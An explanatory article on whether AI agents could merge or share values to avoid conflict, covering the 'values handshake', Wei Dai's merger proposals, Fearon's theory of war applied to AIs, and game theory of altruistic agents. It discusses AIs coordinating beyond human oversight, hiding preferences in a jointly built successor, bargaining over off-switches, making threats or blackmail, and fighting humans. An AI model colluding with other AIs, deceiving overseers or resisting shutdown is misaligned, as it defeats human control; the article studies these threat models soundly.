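# Whether AI agents can credibly merge or share values to avoid bargaining failure and conflict

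## What would it mean for AI agents to merge or match their values?

Value merging is a proposed way for AI agents with different goals to settle a conflict without fighting. The agents agree on a compromise between their goals, then either build a new agent to pursue it or rewrite themselves to do so. The proposal grew out of online discussions about advanced AI and mostly concerns hypothetical agents that can read and alter their own programs.

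The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea in a 2018 essay on cooperation across many universes. He published it on April 1, which gave him room to deny that he meant it, according to Issawiki's entry on the essay, *The Hour I First Believed*. In the essay, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs expand until they meet.

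A war would be bad for both. Either AI might lose and disappear, and both would put resources into weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, and a losing superintelligence might do something drastic, even destroy the universe. If both can predict how the war would go, there is also little point in fighting it. They could sign an ordinary treaty and take half the universe each, but Alexander thinks that AIs which trusted each other would have a better option. Suppose the paperclip maker has a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack maker 40%. Both replace their own programs with that of an agreed "child" AI, whose goal is a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. The child can use each resource for whatever it suits best without any trading, and an outside enemy faces one opponent instead of two.

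The story depends heavily on the assumptions that the AIs agree on each side's odds of winning and that they trust each other. If the AIs predict so well that they know who would win, those odds are close to 100-0, and the weaker side's claim to a share rests mainly on the damage it could do while losing.

### The case in numbers

An example with invented numbers makes the terms exact. Suppose the universe holds 100 units of matter. Each unit in one half can make two paperclips or one thumbtack, and each unit in the other half can make one paperclip or two thumbtacks. A war would destroy a fifth of everything.

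A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes. Here each AI's utility is the number of its favourite objects. When an outcome is uncertain, the agent maximises its *expected utility*, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The whole universe would yield 150 of either object, but the winner of a war could make only 120 from what remained. War is worth 0.6 × 120 = 72 to the paperclip maker and 0.4 × 120 = 48 to the thumbtack maker. These two numbers are the *disagreement point*, the expected utility each agent gets if they reach no agreement.

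| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected result) | 72 | 48 |
| Treaty that splits both kinds of matter 60-40 | 90 | 60 |
| The same treaty, after the AIs swap 20 units of matter one for one | 110 | 80 |
| All matter goes to the object it suits | 100 | 100 |

Both AIs prefer the treaty to war, and both prefer either of the last two outcomes to the treaty, but they disagree about which of those two is better. Both of those outcomes lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible outcomes in which no agent can gain without another losing. A *bargaining failure* occurs when agents end with an outcome they all like less than some agreement they could have made. War is the more damaging example, and the plain treaty is a milder one, since a simple swap would have left both sides better off.

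The swap also shows that two separate AIs can reach the frontier by trading. The case for merging therefore depends on how hard it is to trade and whether both AIs would keep the deal.

To illustrate the second of these, suppose the two AIs draw lots for the whole universe, with 60-40 odds, instead of going to war. If the thumbtack maker wins the draw, the paperclip maker is supposed to give up everything, but it would still win a war 60% of the time, so it attacks. The thumbtack maker then gets the universe only if it wins both the draw and the war, a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. It foresees this and refuses to draw lots. The paperclip maker lacks a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe it will carry out. A *transparent agent*, one whose utility function or program others can inspect and verify, might supply one, because the other side could check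 whether it would honour the draw. A merger goes further, because once both AIs have handed everything to the child, no paperclip maker is left with a reason to attack.

These terms all describe an agent's goals as a function that someone could in principle write down, but an AI trained as a neural network may not contain such a function in any readable form. That makes it harder to merge two AIs' values by averaging their functions, though the AIs could still try to negotiate the design of a successor.

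### Trade or merge

The underlying argument is a decade older than Alexander's essay. Its main source is the programmer Wei Dai. On 14 July 2008, Dai sent a message titled "prove your source code" to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*). Two days later, in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), he started from a question about companies.

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and employees have their own aims and have to be monitored. These costs continue for as long as the merged company exists.

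Dai claims that AIs could avoid this second burden. Two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and would transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each *weight* sets how much one original agent's utility counts. The originals would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a *singleton*, a single agent in charge of everything.

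The comparison with companies is useful, but it is very favourable to the merged AI. An AI spread over two galaxies would have to work through many distant parts, and Dai's message contains no argument that those parts would keep to the common goal without extra effort. Dai also hedged the conclusion, since the reasoning may seem to assume that an intelligence is fundamentally an optimisation process, a view Dai had previously argued against. Dai suggests that an AI might avoid this problem by first satisfying the goals that do not fit this view, such as answering philosophical questions, and then treating what remains as optimisation.

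The same message describes a second form of merging, for minds that cannot be combined into one. Each could modify itself to maximise a common function while remaining a separate agent. Dai expected this to work just as well if somebody, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. But as groups merge, fewer outsiders remain to play that role. Oddly, merging that relies on a third party would therefore stop at two groups, because nobody would be left outside them.

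Tim Freeman, another contributor to the SL4 discussion, proposed a way for an agent to prove what program it runs. A manufacturing process that both sides monitor builds the agent's replacement, so the other side can watch the stated program being installed. The agent then gives the replacement everything it owns and shuts down. Dai saw that the same equipment could be used for a merger, and called it "secure joint construction" in a comment under *freaky fairness*, a 2009 post about programs that can read each other's source code. Two AIs first bargain until they agree on a procedure for making joint decisions. They then build a new AI together, and each monitors the work to make sure that the new AI follows the procedure. Finally, both transfer their resources to the new AI and shut down. Dai concluded that agents who can merge and agents who know each other's source code seem able to achieve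 the same things.

When asked for something precise enough to program, Dai proposed a small game. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. Each player may then hand its resources to the machine built from its program, which makes that player's moves from then on. Everyone then plays a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dai's solution is for all players to submit the same program and hand over their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has done this and otherwise defects. A player who holds back therefore faces a defecting machine and can do no better than mutual defection, which is worse for that player than the mutual cooperation available by joining.

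This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone, but it isn't the only one. If each player expects the other to keep its resources and defect, neither gains by handing anything over. The game also assumes a construction service that both players trust, and establishing one is a large part of what makes merging hard.

Dai devoted a post to the approach at the end of July 2009. Alexander's essay later added the paperclips and thumbtacks example and the name "values handshake". Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, presents merging as one example of how AIs will probably coordinate more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can. It is mainly about the implications for human laws and for AIs that people can shut down or correct.

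### Matching values and sharing them in part

The proposals so far are all forms of *merging*, which replaces two or more agents' separate utility functions with one compromise function, either by creating a joint successor or by rewriting all the agents to share it. Agents can also have compatible goals without negotiating.

*Value matching* means that agents have the same or nearly the same goals while remaining separate agents. Copies of one AI system are the obvious candidates. If a developer runs a thousand copies of the paperclip maker, and each wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, the copies have nothing to compromise over, because it doesn't matter to any of them which one makes the paperclips. But copies that run identical code can still have conflicting goals. If each copy instead wants to maximise the number of paperclips that it makes itself, the copies will compete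 for metal, because "itself" refers to a different agent in each case.

*Partial value sharing* is weaker. An agent gives some weight to another agent's utility alongside its own. The paperclip maker might, for instance, maximise

paperclips + *a* × thumbtacks,

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. In the example above, a unit of thumbtack-suited matter yields one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If *a* is below 0.5, the paperclip maker would still turn that unit into a paperclip. If *a* is above 0.5, two thumbtacks count for more than one paperclip, and it would rather see the thumbtacks made. When the thumbtack maker cares about paperclips to the same degree, the two AIs agree on the best use of all 100 units, even though their utility functions still differ.

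That result depends on the matter being so varied. If every unit could make either one paperclip or one thumbtack, each AI would want all the matter used for its own product at any value of *a* below 1. They would still be in conflict, though with less at stake than two wholly selfish agents.

### What the handshake leaves open

Alexander's AIs settle on a 60-40 mix, but it isn't obvious what that means. If the ratio applies to the objects, the child in the example makes about 112 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks. If the ratio sets the weights in a sum, the child makes 100 of each, because even at the lower weight two thumbtacks (2 × 0.4) count for more than one paperclip (1 × 0.6). In a universe of uniform matter, the same weights would lead the child to make only paperclips, and the thumbtack maker would not have agreed to merge. Within two months of the first proposal, *Bayesian rationality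 vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a similar problem, in which two AIs each need 60% of the universe to get any utility at all. A child that maximised a weighted sum would back whichever goal was likelier to succeed, so the AI with the worse prospects would refuse to merge. Choosing a compromise is thus partly a mathematical problem (what form the merged function takes) and partly a bargaining problem, since the paperclip maker prefers 110 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks to 100 of each, while the thumbtack maker prefers 100 of each.

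Somebody also has to verify the compromise, because both AIs have a motive to cheat. One could hide a preference for paperclips in the child's program, or overstate its strength before the weights are set. Joint construction guards against the first kind of cheating only if each AI can understand what the other is building, and it doesn't guard against the second. In Alexander's story, neither problem arises because the AIs trust each other and agree on the odds from the start.

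Whether the compromise lasts depends on its form. With a joint successor, the original agents are no longer around to go back on the compromise, unless one of them has kept a hidden copy or some resources. Agents that rewrote themselves are still separate and can still modify themselves, so an agent able to adopt the common function may also be able to drop it once it has grown stronger. Copies with matching values have no agreement to break, but their goals may drift apart as they learn from different experiences.

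## Why do rational agents fight, and which causes could shared values remove?

A merger can prevent a war only if it removes the war's cause, and it isn't obvious why rational agents would fight at all. The paperclip and thumbtack makers, for example, both preferred several available deals to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what could stop rational states from finding such a deal. Several writers have since applied his answers to conflicts involving AIs.

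### Deals that beat war

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and the war costs each side 10. War is then worth (0.6 × 100) − 10 = 50 to A and (0.4 × 100) − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*, and its width (here 20) equals the combined costs of war.

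Superior strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100, and B would still do better to accept a small share than to fight. Fearon therefore rejects several familiar explanations of war as incomplete. No world government stops states from fighting, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but neither fact explains why the two sides fail to agree on a split that both would prefer to war.

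The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. If the two sides dislike risk, the range is wider, because they value a guaranteed share more than a gamble that yields the same share on average.

### Private information

Now suppose that A doesn't know how much a war would cost B. With probability *q*, B is tough: war costs it 5, so fighting is worth 35 to it. Otherwise B is weak: war costs it 30, so fighting is worth only 10. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts or fights. (If the offer exactly matches what B expects from fighting, B accepts.)

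A can avoid war by offering 35, which both types of B accept, and keep 65. Or A can offer 10, which only a weak B accepts. A then keeps 90 if B is weak and gets a war worth 50 if B is tough, for an average of 90(1 − *q*) + 50*q*, or 90 − 40*q*. This is more than 65 whenever *q* is below 0.625. If *q* is 0.4, the low offer is worth 74 on average, so A makes it, and war follows 40% of the time. A's choice is rational because the better deal it gets from a weak B outweighs the risk of war with a tough one.

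B can't solve this problem just by telling A which type it is. If A offered 35 to anyone who claimed to be tough, a weak B would make the claim too, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves a general version of this for equilibria of his model in which A doesn't choose its demand at random. If B faces no penalty for what it announces, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same. To be believed, a tough B has to do something that a weak B would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and these actions are often convincing because they could start a war.

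Sometimes a state that is stronger than its opponent believes also has a reason to keep quiet. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew more about their own army's recent reforms. Fearon argues that they could not just announce these advantages, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

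Unlike states, AIs might be able to avoid such a fight by letting each other inspect their programs. If B could prove this way that it is tough, A could offer it 36 and keep 64, which is better for both than fighting. This would work only if the program revealed how much B would lose by fighting, and if reading it didn't also show A how to win.

Offering B a merger instead of a share of the prize does not by itself reduce the risk of war. Suppose A proposes a joint successor whose goals give B the equivalent of either 35 or 10. B compares the proposal with war exactly as before, so A is just as tempted to offer too little. A merger does help if it creates extra value. If a joint successor could make the prize worth 120 in total, A would keep 85 after the safe offer and get an average of 110 − 60*q* from the risky one, so it would gamble only when *q* is below about 0.42. A is less tempted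 because it now loses more if B refuses, but at *q* = 0.4 it would still narrowly prefer the risky offer.

In this example, whether war breaks out depends on which type B happens to be. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, generalizes from this to argue that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

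### The inability to commit

Private information is a poor explanation for long wars. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) cites figures from Fearon showing that 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Powell adds that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more should have brought the two sides closer to a deal.

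Fearon's other main explanation is the lack of credible commitments, the problem that kept the paperclip and thumbtack makers from drawing lots. Dai gave an example in the discussion of the 2019 post on coordination among AIs, replying to a commenter who claimed that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win. In the example, two countries both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. If they can't, A attacks anyway when it loses the roll, so B's chance of being taken over rises from 90% to 99%.

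This assumes that the stakes are high. A gains from attacking after a lost roll only if it values conquering B at more than about $1.1 trillion. B does better to reject the die and fight at once if it values its independence at more than $10 trillion. Above those values, both countries can agree exactly on the odds and still go to war.

Dai also considered a deal in which B surrenders with certainty and receives compensation for giving up its 10% chance of survival. After the surrender, A could take the compensation back. A joint successor wouldn't have the same incentive, provided its goals actually included B's share.

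#### Shifting power

A deal can also fail because one side expects to become stronger. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war now would get all of it. A's chance of winning is 60% this year but will be 90% from next year onwards. Each side would still lose 10 by fighting.

- If B fights now, it can expect (0.4 × 1,000) − 10 = 390.
- If B waits, the most A can give it this year is 100. From next year, B can hold out only for what a war would then be worth to it, which is (0.1 × 900) − 10 = 80. The total is at most 180.

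B therefore attacks now. Yet a steady split of 60 a year for A and 40 for B would be worth 600 and 400, compared with 590 and 390 from war. The split fails because A will want to renegotiate as soon as it is stronger. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later invasion.

He sees this concern in the German leadership of 1914, which worried about the growth of Russian power, although he doubts that it alone caused the First World War. He also notes that a rising state may want to give away or limit its new strength so that its rival won't attack. A merger would be an extreme way to do this. A and B would create a successor now, on terms that reflect their present odds, and the successor would get all of A's future growth. A would rather wait and demand better terms next year, but it would rather merge than be attacked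 today. However, the merger has to be finished before power shifts, or B will face the same problem as before.

#### The advantage of striking first

Commitment can fail even when power stays constant over time. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first, but only 45% of the time if B does. To hold off, A must get at least 75 − 10 = 65 from peace, and B must get at least 55 − 10 = 45. Together they need 110, but there's only 100 to share. Fearon compares them to gunslingers in a town without a sheriff, who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight but can't credibly promise not to shoot each other in the back.

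He doubts that first-strike advantages often have such an extreme effect between states. More often they narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. For AIs, the size of this effect would depend on technologies that may not exist yet, such as cyberattacks that disable an opponent before it can respond.

#### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to split. Fearon accepts that this could cause war in principle but thinks it less important than the other two explanations, because states can usually pay each other compensation, take turns or draw lots. Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem. A and B would both prefer a 60-40 lottery to war, but whoever lost the lottery could still fight, as in Dai's example.

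Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause three kinds of commitment problem: wars to stop a rival's rise, surprise attacks, and disputes over things that themselves confer power. Conceding such a thing strengthens the other side, which can then demand more. Fearon's example is the Soviet demand in 1939 for some small Finnish islands. The Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

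An unfinished merger raises the same worry. An AI that hands its computers and weapons to a joint successor can no longer defend itself. If the other AI delays its own transfer, even briefly, it gains the sort of sudden advantage that makes attack worthwhile. Joint construction therefore needs a way to make both sides hand over their resources at the same time, or in steps so small that neither gains much by stopping halfway.

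### What a merger could remove

The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with broadly human capabilities, would avoid costly conflicts by themselves. One part, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists the possible causes, keeping private information and the inability to commit from Fearon and adding *miscoordination* and *conflict-prone preferences*. Clifton argues informally that the list is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases.

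Fearon's account leaves out miscoordination because he assumes that agents will settle on an efficient outcome if one is available. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs about the others. In the example with a prize of 100, A might irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 65 while B commits to no less than 45. Each side would have accepted the other's demand had it not committed to its own, but the demands add up to 110, so the two go to war.

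Conflict-prone preferences make war less unpleasant for the agents themselves. An agent may enjoy taking risks, or insist on punishing anyone who refuses its preferred deal. It may also be *spiteful*, meaning that it would bear a cost to harm another agent. Suppose B would give up one unit of its own to take two from A. The range of deals that beat war then shrinks from 50–70 to about 50–63. If both sides cared as much about harming each other as about their own gains, the range would disappear. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder forms leave less room for error when the agents are also uncertain or unable to commit. (How evolution, or AI training, might produce spite is a separate question.)

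A completed merger might remove each cause of conflict, but the same cause might prevent the agents from completing the merger.

| Cause of conflict | Would a completed merger remove it? | Could it block the merger? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Yes, because the originals no longer bargain | Yes, because each side can exaggerate its strength to get a larger weight |
| Inability to commit | Yes, if neither side has kept back resources or a copy | Yes, because handing over resources leaves an agent exposed |
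| Miscoordination | Yes, because one agent now decides | Yes, because the sides can insist on incompatible weights |
| Conflict-prone preferences | Only if the compromise leaves them out | Yes, because they reduce the number of deals that beat war |

The assessments for a completed merger assume a joint successor that controls its own parts. Agents that rewrite themselves but remain separate may still misjudge what the others are doing, and so may agents whose values already match. Two copies that want the same things have no reason to lie about their strength or break a deal, but they can still fail to coordinate.

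Shared values could most clearly help with commitment problems. Clifton mentions the "value handshake" as a way to make a treaty credible. If Powell is right that uncertainty explains long wars poorly, commitment problems are an important cause to address. But the merger can't provide the trust that the agents need while they are building the successor.

A merger does not settle conflicts with anyone outside it. Two AIs that combine their resources may suddenly become much stronger than a third. On Powell's account of shifting power, that prospect would give the third AI a reason to attack before the merger was complete. It might hold back if the other two could credibly offer it a place in the merger or guarantee its share in some other way.

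### Why capable AIs might still fight

Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable AIs might fail to solve these problems, although they could, for instance, let each other inspect copies of themselves or build successors that are easier to verify.

The first is pressure during the early development of AGI. Suppose several AGIs are growing in power at once and can't inspect each other's programs. Each could design a more transparent successor, but this would take time and effort that a rival might spend on getting ahead. An AI that stopped to make itself trustworthy could end up at a permanent disadvantage. In the example of shifting power, a one-year delay was enough to make war the better choice for B.

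AIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves, understand an opponent's program or foresee how their own commitments could lead to war. During that period, they might be no better than humans at avoiding conflict. It is unclear how long the period would last.

Finally, there may be fundamental computational limits. What a complex AI civilisation would fight for may depend on so many details that the only way to find out is to run simulations of it that require a lot of computation. Even then, the other side might struggle to verify that it had received the real program. Unlike the first two problems, this one might persist as AIs become more advanced, because the systems they need to understand would become more complicated too.

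All three concern disclosure and commitment. Agents that could disclose and commit perfectly could still make incompatible demands, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what others have done. Clifton suggests that agents agree in advance on a fallback procedure for bargaining again if their demands conflict. Clifton also refers to *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

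A partial improvement could even make matters worse. If an agent gets better at making its commitments credible, it may issue more threats, and some of those threats will fail and it will have to carry them out. Clifton says that unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies such conflicts, supports this. The same concern applies to an AI that can change its own values, since it may be able to make itself want revenge as well as compromise. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AGI might alter its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining and keeping promises, but also at making threats and blackmailing others.

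### War between AIs and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AIs and humans. He considers AIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human levels of power. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain with us. He argues that several causes of war would be unusually strong for AIs between these extremes.

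One cause is disagreement about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a probability of victory. Neither side would have earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Many people might also assume that AIs could never be more than tools, and so put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see nothing to negotiate. Some of this falls outside Fearon's strict theory, which holds that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. If two sides disagreed because they analysed the same data differently, Fearon would attribute that to limited rationality. Sharing information wouldn't necessarily remove such a disagreement, whether between humans and AIs or between two AIs built in different ways.

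Goldstein also expects large shifts in power. AIs may improve steadily as developers train them with more data and computing power, or abruptly if new abilities appear without warning or AIs begin to improve themselves. Humans who expect this would doubt that an AI would keep a bargain once it was stronger. Agreements on the most important subjects of negotiation would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and allowing it to improve itself would weaken humans relative to it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would bring a limited shift in power.

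That seems too pessimistic if the shifts can be kept small. In Fearon's analysis of territory that confers military power, war occurs only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly raise one side's chances of winning. If an AI could improve in small, measurable steps, humans might be able to get something in return for each step. Goldstein's argument is stronger where progress comes in sudden jumps, which he considers among the most dangerous cases.

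Goldstein's remaining cause of war, the lack of *focal points*, mainly concerns how a war might escalate. A focal point is a solution that stands out to both sides without discussion, such as a coastline where both armies stop. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that limits it alone gets nothing, so each will do so only if it expects the other to. Human armies can agree to spare cities and civilians because both sides have them. An AI may have neither, so it would have less to offer in exchange for restraint.

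Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they increase, making AIs more like humans, and giving AIs a role in democratic institutions. None of these requires AIs and humans to share values. He wants institutions that would give AIs a reason to cooperate whatever their goals are.

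## Do agents that care about each other's goals always cooperate?

Two agents that can't merge, or don't trust each other enough to try, could still come to care somewhat about each other's goals. That usually makes conflict less attractive, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Moderate caring can turn one kind of conflict into another, and even agents with identical goals can end up with an outcome none of them wants.

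### A Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that care

Under partial value sharing, each agent maximises its own payoff plus *a* times the other's, where "payoff" means what an agent gets for itself, excluding any concern for the other. The agents are selfish when *a* = 0 and both maximise the sum of their payoffs when *a* = 1.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

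| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Value to A, including its concern for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3*a* |
| Only A defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only B defects | 0 | 5 | 5*a* |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + *a* |

If A expects B to cooperate, A compares 3 + 3*a* with 5, and cooperates only if *a* is above 2/3. If A expects B to defect, it compares 5*a* with 1 + *a*, and cooperates if *a* is above 1/4. When both agents care to the same degree, there are three cases:

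- Below 1/4, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, just as selfish agents do.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does.
- Above 2/3, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

The middle case is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to keep going if the other will swerve. Suppose *a* is 1/2. If B is going to defect, A cooperates, because it loses only 1 by doing so and B gains 4, which A counts as 2. If B is going to cooperate, A defects, because it gains 2 and B loses 3, which A counts as only 1.5. So in a stable outcome, one agent cooperates and the other defects, and each would rather be the defector.

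If nothing settles who gives way, both agents may choose at random. In the random equilibrium at *a* = 1/2, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and gets an average payoff of about 2.6, much better than the 1 that selfish agents get but less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But each agent now has a reason to commit first. An agent that visibly locks itself into defecting gets 5, because its partner then does best to cooperate and accept 0. If both lock themselves in at once, they get 1 each, which is the kind of miscoordination that Clifton describes.

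Caring about the other agent's goals is also risky when only one agent does it. If *a* is 1/2 for A and 0 for B, B always defects and A cooperates anyway. This example doesn't show whether selection would favour agents like A.

The middle case is different if a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5 and mutual defection gives each agent 2 instead of 1. When *a* is between 1/3 and 1, each agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so they may both cooperate or get stuck defecting.

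### How much caring is enough?

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) proposed a way to measure how much caring a game requires. They add a multiple, α, of the whole group's payoff to each agent's own. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium. In the first example above, a lone defector gains 2 and the group loses 1 (its total falls from 6 to 5), so the level is 2 divided by 1, or 2. Since the group's total includes the agent's own payoff, each agent then counts its own payoff three times and the other's twice, so *a* is again 2/3.

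The effect of group size depends on whether the total benefit of each cooperative act grows with the group. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises every other agent's by 2. With two agents, each must give the other's payoff at least 1/2 the weight of its own to be willing to cooperate. With eleven, a weight of 1/20 on each other agent's payoff is enough, because one act of cooperation helps ten others. In a *public goods game*, by contrast, the agents equally divide a fixed multiple of their total contributions. If the multiple is 2, the required weight rises from 1/3 with four agents to almost 1/2 with a hundred, because each contributor gets back less of its own money.

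Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, agents choose how much of a shared resource to take, and each unit becomes less valuable as their total use rises. The group does best when it takes half of the resource in total. If two agents each take 0.25 and one switches to 0.26, that agent gains about 0.0024 while the group loses only 0.0001. For smaller increases, the agent's gain is even larger relative to the group's loss, so only agents with *a* = 1 would take exactly the amount that is best for the group.

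But the problem is less serious than the infinite level makes it seem. With *a* = 0.9, the two agents would take about 51% of the resource between them and lose less than 0.1% of the best possible total, compared with 11% for selfish agents. Getting close to the best outcome may be good enough for agents trying to avoid a damaging conflict.

#### Sharing payoffs by contract

Selfish agents can also give each other a reason to cooperate by agreeing to share their payoffs. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much of its own payoff each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. In the first example above, each agent could keep 60% and hand over 40%. A selfish agent under this contract acts just like a caring agent with *a* = 2/3, because 40 is two-thirds of 60.

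In larger groups, however, sharing payoffs is much more demanding than caring. Suppose an agent gives up 1 by cooperating, and the others receive 3 divided equally among them. To cooperate, an agent that cares needs to value each other agent's payoff only 1/3 as much as its own, whether there is one other agent or 99. Under the contract, two agents could each keep up to 75% of their own payoffs and still cooperate, but a hundred agents could each keep only about 3%, because each would have to share with so many others.

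Willis and colleagues find that agents can avoid this by choosing who receives the reward they give away. If the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation helps only its neighbour, every agent can keep 75% of its reward, however large the ring is, as long as it gives the rest to the neighbour whose cooperation it needs.

These contracts need a currency that all the agents value equally and a way to make the agreement binding, so they don't remove the commitment problem. An agent may also refuse to sign. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 4, so a player that already expects the other to cooperate does better without the contract.

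### When caring makes things worse

Caring can also create a problem that selfish agents wouldn't have. Suppose two agents use an old communication standard, which is worth 2 to each of them but nothing to an agent that uses it alone. A new standard is worth 3 to any agent that adopts it, whatever the other does. Selfish agents would both switch and get 3 each. But an agent that switches alone gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 2. If *a*, the weight each agent puts on the other's payoff relative to its own, is above 1/2, neither wants to switch alone, so both may stay with the old standard.

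Similar effects occur in *congestion games*, in which drivers choose routes and each road becomes slower as more of them use it. The *price of anarchy* is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. If each road's delay rises in a straight line with traffic, this ratio can be as high as 2.5 for selfish drivers. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, report a formula from *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) for drivers that care about everyone else's delay with weight *a*:

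(5 + 4*a*) / (2 + *a*).

The ratio rises with *a* and reaches 3 at *a* = 1, even though all the drivers then want to minimise the same total. They can get stuck in an arrangement that they could improve only if several of them changed routes together. In the worst of these arrangements, some driver could shorten its own journey by changing route, as a selfish driver would, but it stays put because the change would delay others by at least as much.

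This is a worst case, but in the best equilibrium the delay is at most 2/(1 + *a*) times the minimum, according to another result from Chen and colleagues that Apt and Schäfer cite. That limit falls from 2 for selfish drivers to 1 for drivers who care fully. Caring therefore makes it more important for the drivers to settle on the right equilibrium.

In simpler games, caring improves even the worst equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that if every driver uses just one road and all choose from the same roads, the limit on the worst equilibrium falls from 4/3 to 1 as the share of completely altruistic drivers rises from none to all.

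A mixture of selfish and altruistic agents can do worse than either group alone. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considers roads shared by benevolent self-driving cars and selfish human drivers. For a common class of road networks, the worst-case harm from adding altruists peaks when they make up exactly half of the traffic and disappears as their share approaches zero or one. For any share in between, it exceeds the worst-case harm from selfishness when nobody is altruistic. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that games with altruists often have no stable pattern of routes, although one exists when delays increase linearly with traffic.

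All of these results concern agents that choose separately. If the drivers could plan their routes together and trust each other to follow the plan, drivers with *a* = 1 would have no reason to accept a bad equilibrium.

### Agents with identical goals

In a *stag hunt*, two agents can hunt a stag together and get 4 each, or either can hunt hares and be sure of 3. An agent that hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A selfish agent will hunt the stag only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same.

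If both agents maximise their combined payoff, each needs to be only 37.5% confident that the other will hunt the stag, because catching it now counts for 8. Hunting hares is still an equilibrium, though. If each expects the other to hunt hares, they get 6 between them, and an agent that switched to the stag alone would reduce the total to 3.

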